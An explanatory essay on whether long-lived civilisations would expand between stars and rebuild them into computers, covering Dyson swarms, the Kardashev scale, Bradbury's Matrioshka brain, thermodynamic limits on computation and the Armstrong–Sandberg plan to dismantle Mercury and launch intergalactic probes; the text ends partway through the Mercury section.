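# Would expanding civilisations turn star systems into computers?

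## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Some physicists, roboticists, economists and other writers on the far future argue that any technological civilisation that lasts long enough will spread from star to star, rebuild the matter it finds into computers, run them on starlight and leave no room for anyone else. They expect this whether its members are animals or machines. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) gives a short version of this argument in *The Great Filter*. He expects colonists who can control matter atom by atom to care mainly about the atoms and negentropy at a new site, and about how convenient the site is. Negentropy is how far a system is from its maximum entropy, and ordinary computation uses it up. He thinks the colonists' descendants would fill almost every place that has usable mass or negentropy, moving outwards at close to the speed of light and overpowering any less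 developed life on the way.

### Expansion, conversion and displacement

That story combines three processes that can happen more or less independently. Expansion means spreading to other star systems, whatever the travellers do on arrival. Conversion means using most of a star system's matter and energy to build and run machines, here mainly computers. Displacement means occupying places where another civilisation exists or would otherwise have arisen. An argument for one of these processes often doesn't support the others.

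The Voyager and Pioneer probes, now on their way out of the solar system, are a small real precedent for expansion. Wright, Mullan and colleagues estimate in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) that the probes need about 100,000 years to cover a distance comparable to that of the nearest stars. Their power supplies will have failed long before then, and they won't turn any star system into a computer. Settlers could be almost as unobtrusive. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart pictured colonists filling the Galaxy much as people have filled the Earth, which would require planets but no machinery around the stars.

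A civilisation can convert the matter around it without expanding to other stars. Freeman Dyson's 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* described a species that rebuilds its planetary system into a shell of living space around its star. The shell is a habitat, not specifically a computer. In Hans Moravec's essay *The Senses Have No Future*, robots hemmed in by their neighbours "grow in place", turning inert matter, and even their own limbs, into ever smaller computing elements.

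Displacement is the hardest idea to find on its own, since a civilisation normally has to travel before it can crowd out another. The nearest case is a fleet of predatory probes, an idea Hanson takes from the scientist and novelist David Brin. The probes destroy other life and move on, and nobody settles or rebuilds the emptied systems. Hanson doubts that the probes would leave these systems uncolonised, because colonising each one would give them more probes and deny material to competitors. His doubt rests on a separate argument about competition, which a person could reject and still believe in the probes.

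### What an attractor would have to be

The strongest form of the claim treats a converted universe as an attractor, meaning an outcome that many starting points lead to and that tends to persist once reached. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom and returns there if nudged, whereas a pencil balanced on its point has to start in exactly that position and falls at the first draught. If one civilisation built one enormous computer, that outcome could be of either kind.

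The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a similar problem in *The Future of Humanity*, where the long-run outcome is an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. He reasons that the cause of the collapses cannot be an accident peculiar to some civilisations, or something an advanced civilisation has a realistic chance of counteracting, because the cycle would then eventually break. Claims about permanent conversion must meet similar demands, which come down to three tests.

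Turning a star system into a computer is feasible if physics allows it and there is enough material and energy to build the computer by steps a civilisation could actually take.

Breadth is the question of whether many kinds of agent would choose to turn star systems into computers, or be selected for doing so. A selection effect is a pattern that arises because only some strategies survive or stay in view, whatever most agents want. Hanson relies on one when he argues that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or decline to replicate will be outnumbered by colonists who do none of these things.

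The question of persistence is whether the outcome survives when some agents dissent. Hanson observes that Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, and that competing peoples in Europe eventually filled the gap. He expects the same in space even if most of humanity's descendants prefer to stay at home, provided their society has enough internal competition for many members to hold unusual views and act on them. This condition is important because dissenters cannot stop others from leaving just by staying home, but might if they control the launch sites.

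Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explaining the absence of aliens by a typical habit, such as losing interest in travel or retreating into computer simulations, while overlooking the minority who may not share it. Such an explanation works only if the habit holds for every species. This is a good point, and it makes it more likely that some species travel, but what they would build when they arrive remains an open question.

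### From one planet's power to one star's

Dyson took as a working hypothesis that a species millions of years older than ours would have expanded to the limits Malthus described, where population presses against resources. In our solar system, those limits are the matter in Jupiter, about 2 × 10³⁰ grams, and the Sun's light. He then checked that using them was "not absurd". Industry growing at 1 per cent a year expands a trillionfold in roughly 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would need about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's matter would amount to 200 grams per square centimetre, a layer two or three metres thick. Dyson thought this was enough for a habitable shell and the machinery to collect the sunlight.

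The arithmetic bears on feasibility. The rest of the argument depends on the Malthusian premise, and Dyson's confidence in it varies. Early in the paper he says only that intelligent species in other systems may have enclosed their stars. By the end he thinks one should expect any intelligent species, "barring accidents", to do so within a few thousand years of starting industrial development.

Dyson's wording suggested a solid shell, but he explained in a letter later the same year that he had meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits. That arrangement is now usually called a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that circle a star and capture much of its light. "Dyson sphere" is the looser term for either version.

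A swarm cannot hide its energy use by using the energy efficiently. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that the star's whole output must eventually leave the system as waste heat, because energy does not disappear when a machine uses it. Dyson put the outside of his shell at 200 to 300 kelvin. It would be a dark object about the size of the Earth's orbit, glowing in the infrared at wavelengths around 10 microns, and he proposed that astronomers look for one.

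Four years later the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by the power they command. In the wording that Ćirković (2016) quotes, Type I stood at the level of the Earth at the time, about 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation can harness the energy of its own star, with a completed Dyson sphere as the example, and Type III does the same for a galaxy. Later writers moved Type I up to roughly the sunlight that falls on a planet, and filled the gaps with a decimal formula that most of them credit to Carl Sagan:

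K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts.

| Source of power | Watts | Multiple of human use | Decimal type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human power use in 2018 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 | 1.12 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion | 2.06 |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | about 1.2 × 10³⁷ | about 6 × 10²³ | 3.1 |

The figure for human use comes from Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022). The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest leaves the solar system without hitting anything. The claim is appealing because so much light goes unused.

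Kardashev, like Dyson, assumed that energy use would grow by 1 per cent a year, and calculated that humanity's would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and the Galaxy's in 5,800. The later date cannot be right, because light takes around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Steady percentage growth could in principle carry a civilisation to the limits of one star, but after that the speed of travel limits growth. The scale also measures only power, so a Type II civilisation might be using its star's energy for farming rather than computing.

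### Matter into mind

The idea that the builders would want computers came from people who worked on machine intelligence. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and presumably its successors could do the same. The argument is about design rather than space travel, but it implies that a civilisation with such machines would not have to wait for biological engineers to work out how to rebuild a star system.

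In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) argued that robots turning lunar material into orbiting factories would multiply faster than people in space habitats. A human colony needs air, pressure and gravity, while engineers can design a robot to work in vacuum and hard radiation. Mixed communities with a higher share of machines would outgrow the others, and the human share would dwindle towards nothing. He ended by describing a single combined mind spreading out from the solar system, "converting non-life into mind". If it met another such mind, he thought the two might merge. His version therefore includes expansion and conversion, but not necessarily the displacement of other civilisations.

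*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) gives a reason for civilisations to keep converting matter into computers after they stop expanding. Moravec argues that as settled territory grows, the undeveloped frontier becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of it, and success in competition depends on making finer use of matter already held. He also estimates how much the converted matter could store. He assumes that a human-scale mind with its body and surroundings takes 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million takes 10²⁴. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, so at 100 atoms per bit it could hold 10³⁰ such cities, far more than the 10²² stars he counts in the visible universe. However, nearly all of those atoms are hydrogen and helium inside the Sun, so the estimate assumes that someone has dismantled the star as well as the planets.

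Computronium is matter arranged to compute as well as matter can. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the word in 1991 for a kind of programmable material. No one has made computronium in the current sense, and it is a theoretical limit more than a substance. The best-known plan for a star's worth of it is Robert Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, a computer made of nested Dyson swarms.

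Energy also limits computation. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's whole output would then be enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, if none of the light were wasted. At a tenth of the temperature, the same energy would be enough for ten times as many, so temperature matters as well as power when planning a very large computer.

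Two more inventions connect the computers to interstellar travel. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. Such probes are attractive because their numbers grow exponentially. If every probe makes two more, 37 rounds of copying produce over 10¹¹ of them, about one for each star in the Galaxy. An upload is a human mind run as software that copies the working structure of a brain. In Moravec's early account, a robot surgeon measures a clump of about a hundred neurons, writes a program that behaves the same way, and wires it in. The patient, awake throughout, presses a button to switch between the neurons and the program and confirms that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the neurons and moves to the next clump. An uploaded mind could travel by radio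 at the speed of light if there were a computer at the destination to receive it.

### Fermi's question

If civilisations do all this, we might expect an older one to have reached the Earth already. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised this question over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, and Eric Jones reconstructed the conversation in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) from letters by the three surviving guests. The group had talked about flying saucers on the way to lunch. At the table, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was, and the others laughed because they understood that he meant extraterrestrials. Herbert York, who said his memory of this part was hazy, recalled Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to attempt it.

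Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the argument that aliens do not exist to Hart, who reasoned in 1975 that intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy would eventually have colonised it, and that since they are not here, they do not exist. Hart thought a few million years would be enough to fill the Galaxy, which is around ten billion years old. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with self-replicating machines and allowed them up to 300 million years to fill it using present-day rockets. Gray objects that the inference depends on several unproved assumptions: that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy would fill quickly, that the Earth would be among the colonised worlds, and that the colonised state would then last for millions or billions of years (the persistence test).

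An empty-looking sky bears on the three parts of the claim differently. The absence of settlers on Earth is evidence about expansion but only weak evidence about conversion, because a species that enclosed its own star and stayed there would never have come here, though its waste heat might be visible. As for displacement, if another civilisation had occupied the Earth long ago, nobody would have evolved here to ask Fermi's question. Wright and colleagues point out that, on this reasoning, we could exist only in a galaxy that nobody has yet filled, even if advanced life is common in the universe as a whole. The quiet of our neighbourhood may therefore be a selection effect.

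The emptiness of the sky also doesn't show on its own which belief to give up. Hanson keeps the premise that advanced life expands and visibly rebuilds what it reaches. Jupiter, the asteroid belt and the nearby stars all look like the work of lifeless processes, so he infers that almost nothing gets that far. He concludes that at least one step between dead matter and lasting expansion is very improbable, and this is the "Great Filter" of his title. Someone who thinks civilisations are common can take the same evidence as a reason to doubt that they expand or that they convert what they reach.

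Looking at other galaxies avoids part of the difficulty, because our existence doesn't require them to be empty. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) explains that if Hart is right about the speed of colonisation, most galaxies should contain either no spacefaring species or one that has filled the galaxy. If that species had also turned the galaxy's star systems into computers, the galaxy would give off much of its starlight as infrared.

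## Turning a star into a computer: the Matrioshka brain

Robert Bradbury proposed the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, in 1997. He described it at more length in a 1999 paper, which he admitted was more like a collection of notes. Other writers had imagined "Jupiter brains", planet-sized computers compact enough for signals to cross them quickly. Bradbury was more interested in computing capacity and in how a civilisation might use all the energy its star gives off. His design is a good test of whether a star system could be turned into a computer, because it is specific enough for other people to check the physics.

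### Shell by shell

The innermost shell is a Dyson swarm close to the star. Its collectors absorb starlight, processors behind them compute with the energy, and radiators on the far side emit it as infrared light. These processors run hot, up to the highest temperature their materials can survive. A second swarm, farther out, absorbs the infrared, computes with it at a lower temperature and radiates it at longer wavelengths to a third. This continues until the builders run out of matter for radiators. Every shell has to shed the star's whole output, and a larger surface can do this at a lower temperature, so a shell four times as far out has half the absolute temperature.

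In a 1999 mailing list post, *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, Bradbury put superconducting computers, colder than liquid nitrogen, among the outermost layers, with radiators beyond the orbits of the outer planets. He expected an ageing brain to add more cold layers and use them for long-term storage.

For the processors, Bradbury drew on the engineer Eric Drexler, who had published designs for machines assembled atom by atom, none of which has been built. According to Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Drexler's computer would be the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, and carry out 10²¹ instructions a second. Bradbury says a nanocomputer of about that size would use 100,000 watts, as much as several dozen electric kettles. At that rate, one joule powers about 10¹⁶ instructions, and the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would power about 4 × 10⁴² a second.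 Bradbury's rough estimate, which Bostrom quotes, was 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet.

Very little of that mass would be processors. All the sugar cubes together would fit in a box 160 kilometres on a side. Most of the rest would have to be collectors and radiators, because space has no air or water to carry heat away. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so each sugar cube would need about 220 square metres of radiator, a little less than a tennis court, and the processors would have to be spread apart to make room.

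One of Bradbury's correspondents suggested packing the processors into a cold, planet-like ball and pumping liquid helium through it. Bradbury replied that pumping coolant already takes tens of per cent of the power in a one-centimetre computer and would take more than 99.999 per cent in a planet-sized one. He thought a ball might still suit problems that need fast communication more than power.

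### What sunlight can pay for

Better designs than Drexler's processor may exist, but the Landauer limit sets a ceiling for any computer that erases bits. Dividing the Sun's output by the limit at 300 kelvin gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. The table repeats the calculation for a single shell at five temperatures, assuming that the shell catches all the sunlight and radiates only outwards. Distances are in astronomical units (AU), and 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

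| Shell temperature | Distance from the Sun | Area, relative to the 300 K shell | Bit erasures a second | Time for light to cross the shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 AU | 0.008 | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.6 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 1 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 29 minutes |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 81 | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.3 hours |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 2 days |
| 10 K | 1,500 AU | 810,000 | 4 × 10⁴⁸ | 18 days |

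The coldest shells could hardly be built because they would need too much material. A shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth. All the planets spread over the 30 K shell would form a layer about 0.15 millimetres thick, mostly hydrogen and helium from Jupiter and Saturn. Over the 10 K shell, the layer would be about 0.002 millimetres thick.

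The number of minds this would run depends on how much computation a human brain performs, and estimates of that vary a thousandfold. Bostrom reports two estimates. Moravec's, 10¹⁴ operations a second, is scaled up from the retina's circuitry for enhancing contrast, and the other, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷, is based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* uses energy instead. A nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules to jump a millimetre along an insulated fibre, so a brain running on 10 watts can manage at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second.

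Bradbury's 10⁴² operations a second could run between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ brains. The lower number is over a thousand trillion brains for every person now alive. At the Landauer limit, the 300 K shell could run about 10³⁰ brains if each brain needed 10¹⁷ operations a second and each operation erased one bit. A realistic operation would probably erase many bits, which would reduce that number.

Much of this capacity comes from the star's power output rather than the hardware's efficiency. The Sun could power 4 × 10²⁵ biological brains at 10 watts each, if there were a way to feed and house them. A brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per joule on the highest estimate, the same as Drexler's processor, and a thousandth of that on the lowest.

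Reversible computing could allow more computation from the same energy. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase information, so a computer that keeps enough of a record to run each step backwards can in principle avoid most of this energy loss. But as Bradbury noted in *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999), a reversible machine needs more circuits, more storage for intermediate results and more time to unwind its calculations. Drexler's designs were reversible in this sense, and would lose energy mainly to something like friction.

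Correcting errors also uses energy, because the machine has to erase the wrong bit. A reversible computer that made one error in every million steps would still have to erase one bit per million steps. That would raise the limit on computation a millionfold but not remove it, and the machine would still need radiators.

### Whether the nesting helps

Bradbury's reason for nesting the shells was thrift, since a lone swarm throws away infrared light that a colder swarm could still use. The astronomer Jason Wright examined this idea in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* and found that, for a computer working at the Landauer limit, the inner shells add nothing. He calculates that a shell at temperature T, around a star with output L and surface temperature T\*, can carry out at most

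r = (4/3) × (L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T\*)

erasures a second. This refines the simple division in two ways. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries a third more entropy than the same amount of heat passing into an object at that temperature. The 1/T\* term subtracts the entropy that the starlight already carried when it arrived. For the Sun and a 300 K shell, the two corrections together raise 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ to about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷.

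If a 1,000 K shell is added inside the 300 K one, the inner shell's share of the computing is proportional to 1/1,000 − 1/T\*, and the outer shell's share to 1/300 − 1/1,000. The 1/1,000 terms cancel in the sum, so the two shells together do exactly as much computing as the outer shell could have done alone. The inner shell does about a quarter of the total.

This result assumes ideal equipment, including optical circulators, which send light onwards by a different path from the one it came in on and so keep the shells from heating one another. Nesting the shells doesn't help with worse equipment either. Under a standard formula for the efficiency of engines running at full power, the same two shells would perform about a fifth fewer erasures than the outer one alone.

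Wright also asks where a builder should put a limited amount of matter. For a large shell, the computing rate grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20 per cent. A builder with little material does best to place it as near the star as it can go without melting, because catching more light matters more than using it efficiently. As the supply grows, the satellites begin to shade each other and moving them outwards becomes worthwhile. Even then, he expects the best use of mass will generally be a small, hot swarm, which is nearly the opposite of a brain with frozen outer layers beyond Neptune.

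However, Wright allows one exception that could favour Bradbury's design. If a computer works far above the Landauer limit, and each step uses the same energy at any temperature, a second shell can use the first shell's waste heat to do more steps. Going by Bradbury's own numbers, his machine seems to meet these conditions. Drexler's processor uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules per instruction, about 35,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin. An instruction involves many bits, so the real gap is narrower, though probably still wide.

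In that case, by Wright's formulas, five shells at the temperatures in the table could do useful work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, because they use the same energy repeatedly. Adding a 1,000 K shell inside a 300 K one increases the work by about 60 per cent and the total area by less than 1 per cent, but the 10 K shell needs about 80 times as much area as the other four combined. A smaller version of the design, with two or three warm layers, therefore remains viable. It would outperform a single swarm by a factor of about two, but would lose that advantage as its processors approached the Landauer limit.

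### Keeping the swarm in one piece

Each shell has to be a swarm of separate satellites, because a rigid shell of that size would be unstable and no known material could bear the stress. Satellites can collide. The astronomer Brian Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, worked out how long a swarm would last if its builders stopped steering it. When the orbits are random, a typical satellite can expect its first collision after about

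t ≈ (orbital period) / (2π × fraction of the star's light covered).

For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is two months, but the swarm would not last that long. Satellites on crossing orbits meet at tens of kilometres a second, and a single collision can throw out hundreds of fragments. As *Dust to Dust* (2026) points out, even a tiny fragment moves fast enough to break up a large satellite. Lacki estimates that the whole cascade would reduce a working swarm to rubble in a little over two days.

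The risk of collision depends on how crowded the satellites are and how far they orbit from the star. If there were only 340 objects, each as wide as the Earth, the average wait for a collision would be a million years. By the same formula, the wait would be less than four days in a complete 1,000 K shell and about 360 years in a more distant 30 K shell.

Lacki considers how far builders could reduce collisions by arranging the satellites carefully instead of scattering them at random. Two circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross, like two lines of longitude, so each ring of satellites needs its own distance from the star. The safest layout tilts each ring slightly more than the one inside it. This makes collisions between neighbouring rings gentler, but it leaves most of the shell empty and crowds the satellites together within their rings. Small errors in speed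 then cause collisions inside a ring. The first would be at around a metre a second and fairly harmless, but later ones would do more damage. Once the rings have spread far enough to overlap, the time between collisions is about the same as for random orbits.

Even in an orderly swarm, the gravity of planets or a companion star can make orbits cross within millions of years, and uneven heating by sunlight pushes satellites off course. Lacki concludes that most such swarms would be short-lived by cosmic standards without active upkeep.

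A civilisation could still run a swarm despite the risk of collisions. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) notes that small satellites might steer without fuel, using the pressure of starlight on their panels and of the heat leaving their radiators. The collisions are a bigger problem for the idea of an attractor, a state that is supposed to persist once reached, because a dense swarm persists only while something keeps steering it. If that control failed for a few months, perhaps through a war or a software fault, collisions could reduce the swarm to dust and debris, and anyone rebuilding it would have to start from what was left.

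### One mind or many

The speed of light makes it difficult for a Matrioshka brain to work as a single thinker. A signal takes 29 minutes to cross a 300 K shell around the Sun, whereas a person can recognise a picture in about a tenth of a second. If the swarm's processors ran a mind a million times faster than a human brain, that mind would experience more than fifty years while waiting for a message from the far side. Bradbury accepted that a larger brain thinks more slowly as a whole, and that enlarging it brings diminishing returns.

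Curtis and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between power and delay. To capture all the light, a mind has to spread out and wait for messages to travel between its parts. It could stay unified by confining itself to one compact cluster or a single ring in a low orbit, but most of the light would then escape. They suggest that delay may matter more than total power in determining whether a swarm works as one intelligence or as a loose federation.

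Engineers could reduce the problem in several ways. Each satellite could keep passing its data to the one behind it, so that the data stays in one place as the satellites move. For large transfers, sending a storage device may be quicker than sending a signal. A radio link with a bandwidth of one gigahertz would need about a day to send 10 terabytes. The workshop's example was a swarm about three light years in radius around a black hole. A courier that took a full orbit of some 30,000 years to deliver its data would match the radio link if it carried about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. None of these methods speeds up an urgent message, so the participants favoured software that does nearly all its work locally and shares results only occasionally, with quick local processes controlled by slower ones that cover the whole swarm.

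A converted star might be more like an ecosystem than a brain. The report describes swarms in which separate minds cooperate, compete and follow their own strategies, and one group might broadcast its location against the wishes of the rest. This affects breadth and persistence as well as engineering, because if a converted star holds many agents with different aims, we cannot assume that it will act on one plan or that everyone in it will agree to keep the satellites apart.

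### Black holes and dust

A civilisation that wanted more power than one star supplies could use a brighter source. The workshop concentrated on supermassive black holes, which sit at the centres of galaxies and have a million to a billion times the Sun's mass. The black hole gives off almost no light, but gas spiralling into it can shine with 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁰ watts. The lower figure is close to the combined starlight of the Milky Way. The builders might feed the disc of gas by nudging stars into the hole.

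The delays grow with the power because radiators must be farther away to stay cool. Around a black hole of a million solar masses feeding near its maximum rate, a radiator would have to be about three light years away to stay at 300 kelvin. Ultraviolet light, X-rays and fast winds could completely erode panels in less than a million years, and the many nearby stars could disturb the swarm's orbits. The Milky Way's central black hole is so quiet that a swarm could sit at about 100 AU, but there would be much less power to collect. Curtis and colleagues mention a possible intermediate step, smaller black holes that pull gas from a companion star. These can reach 10³¹ to 10³⁴ watts, at least 20,000 times the Sun's output.

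The astrophysicists Gregory Laughlin and Fred Adams, with colleagues, propose a design without large satellites. They would build a cloud of tiny, star-powered computers from the carbon-rich material that condenses around certain dying stars and drifts outwards on their winds, according to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021). In an extract quoted in Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), they calculate that the cloud would glow at about 150 to 200 kelvin, and count about 200 objects with these basic characteristics in an infrared survey. Natural dust can also make a star glow in the infrared, so the resemblance is weak evidence of computers.

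### Possible, but for what?

There is a fairly strong case that a modest version is feasible, in which a warm swarm catches much of a star's light and computes with it. No known law of physics forbids this, and the energy would be enough for an astronomical number of minds. The frozen outer shells are much harder to justify, and the whole machine would need constant maintenance. Humanity is also very far from building one. Wright estimates that all the solar panels we have put in orbit cover about a tenth of a square kilometre and block around 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

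Much less has been written about who would want such a machine. Dyson set the precedent in 1966, when he declined to discuss motives and adopted the rule that one technological society in a million might feel driven to do anything physics permits. This is a reasonable way to decide what astronomers should look for, but the attractor claim is true only if such projects are common, and one society in a million would make them rare. Wright follows Dyson's approach, and Curtis and colleagues simply assume that a Dyson Mind will seek the largest energy source available.

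Bradbury was less sure. When a correspondent asked whether such brains would reach a comfortable size and stop consuming more, he said this was difficult to predict. He noted that they could suspend themselves for long periods, using energy only to repair damage from cosmic rays and similar hazards. He also thought that reproduction in nature serves to produce variants for selection to act on, and that a mind able to simulate those variants internally might not need to make external copies of itself.

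## Taking Mercury apart and launching probes: the Armstrong–Sandberg plan

Bradbury also worked out how a civilisation might take a planet apart for material, but never published the analysis. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the idea one step in a much larger plan in *Eternity in six hours*. They argue that humanity could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm within a few decades, then use a few hours of the swarm's power to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy still within reach. If people could do this, an older species in another galaxy could have done it already, so Fermi's question would apply to millions of galaxies instead of one.

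Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so they count self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence as achievable within a few thousand years, even if these turn out to be reprogrammed bacteria or modified animal brains. The second is that machines can take over any task people can perform, including building more machines. Size is then no obstacle, because a small factory with enough time and energy can grow into a large one.

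### A replicator the weight of a few acorns

The replicator is the part of the probe that lands and copies itself. Its software and blueprints might weigh a few grams, since DNA holds about 10²¹ bits per gram and experimenters had already stored five megabits at two-thirds of that density.

The mass of the rest of the machine is harder to estimate. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit, from a detailed design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980 for a machine that would need 500 years to copy itself. For their main case they choose 30 grams, by analogy with living things. An acorn can weigh one gram, and they describe it as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. Their replicator would have to crawl over an asteroid, extract metals from the rock and lay out its first solar collectors.

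An acorn, however, grows in soil with air and water, and it does not have to make computer chips. The two estimates differ by a factor of 17 million, and the mass of the whole probe is proportional to whichever is right.

### Why braking needs so much fuel

A launcher at home can accelerate the probe, but the probe has to carry whatever it uses to stop. The rocket equation, adjusted for speeds close to that of light, gives its mass before braking:

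starting mass = final mass × exp[ artanh(v/c) / (u/c) ]

Here v is the speed to lose, u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust and c is the speed of light. The exhaust speed depends on what share of the fuel's mass becomes useful energy. The plan assumes 18.5 per cent for antimatter annihilating with ordinary matter, 0.375 per cent for fusion and 0.083 per cent for fission. After allowing for the engine's weight, it puts the exhaust speeds at 57, 8.4 and 4 per cent of the speed of light, respectively.

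Because exhaust speed is inside the exponential, these differences have enormous effects. To stop from half the speed of light, an antimatter probe must start at 2.6 times its final mass, a fusion probe at about 700 times and a fission probe at about a million times. For a 30-gram replicator, the starting masses are:

| Speed to lose | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 79 grams | 20 kilograms | 31 tonnes |
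| 80% | 208 grams | 14 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 99% | 3.2 kilograms | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than the mass of Jupiter |

Armstrong and Sandberg's practical combinations, rounded up, are a 35-tonne fission probe at 50 per cent of light speed, a 15-tonne fusion probe at 80 per cent and a 5-kilogram antimatter probe at 99 per cent. They also consider a 1-kilogram probe without a braking rocket, for galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe would remove most of its speed on the way.

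Armstrong and Sandberg admit that the fission rocket is probably where their claim to be conservative is weakest. They assume it gets 90 per cent of the theoretical energy from its uranium. At 50 per cent, which they say is roughly what current reactor designs could reach, the probe would weigh several thousand tonnes instead of 35. The rocket also has to burn its own structure as it slows, until only the replicator is left. A nuclear chain reaction cannot run on a few grams of uranium, and if the reactor stopped working when the probe weighed a kilogram, it would still be moving at nearly 14 per cent of light speed.

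The fuel would also decay during the trip. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, so a probe that coasted at half the speed of light for two billion years would arrive with less than a fifth of its supply. The tritium in the fusion rocket has a half-life of only 12 years. It decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium but is harder to ignite. A longer-lived nuclear fuel might solve the uranium problem, and a magnetic sail, which brakes against a galaxy's magnetic field, might avoid both problems. Armstrong and Sandberg leave sails out to be cautious, but their plan may need one.

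### Dust and launching

At 99 per cent of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, which is the most the plan assumes a probe can survive. The number of probes needed for one to arrive safely is

exp(distance × cross-section of the probe × density of dangerous grains).

For the farthest galaxies this comes to 31 probes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. Two are enough at the lower speeds. The amount of dust is another of the weakest inputs, because the number of probes depends exponentially on it too. Ten times as many dangerous grains would raise the 31 probes to about 700 trillion, although nearer galaxies would still be within reach. The calculation assumes that each probe folds up to a cross-section of one square centimetre. A 35-tonne rod of uranium that thin would be 18 kilometres long. A wider probe would meet more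 dust, but might have room for a shield.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching the probes with a laser, a particle beam or a coilgun, which accelerates objects with a row of electromagnets. They assume that half the energy ends up in the probe. A coilgun would have to be about 14 million kilometres long to bring a probe to half the speed of light, even if it accelerated the probe at 100,000 times the Earth's gravity, so a beam looks more practical.

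Each probe would then fly straight to its own galaxy, since a longer journey takes more time but hardly any more energy. The expansion of the universe limits how far the probes can go. They could reach about 116 million galaxies at 50 per cent of light speed, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.1 billion at 99 per cent. On arrival, each probe would build copies of itself and send them to the galaxy's stars.

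### The Mercury feedback loop

Launching so many probes takes a large part of a star's energy output, so the plan starts with building a Dyson swarm. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Machines use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest is used for refining or lost. Half the rock is suitable for collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit. The collectors then beam power back to Mercury for more mining, delivering a third of the solar energy that reaches them.

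On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material in a year to make about 135 more. A collector could therefore launch the material for another like it in under three days, but the new one would not start working for another five years. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

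A simplified version of the loop, which treats the energy needed to lift a kilogram as constant, takes 36 years with the same inputs. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Years to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Collectors take 1 year to make and place | 10 |
| Collectors take 10 years | 63 |
| Half as much power for lifting | 41 |
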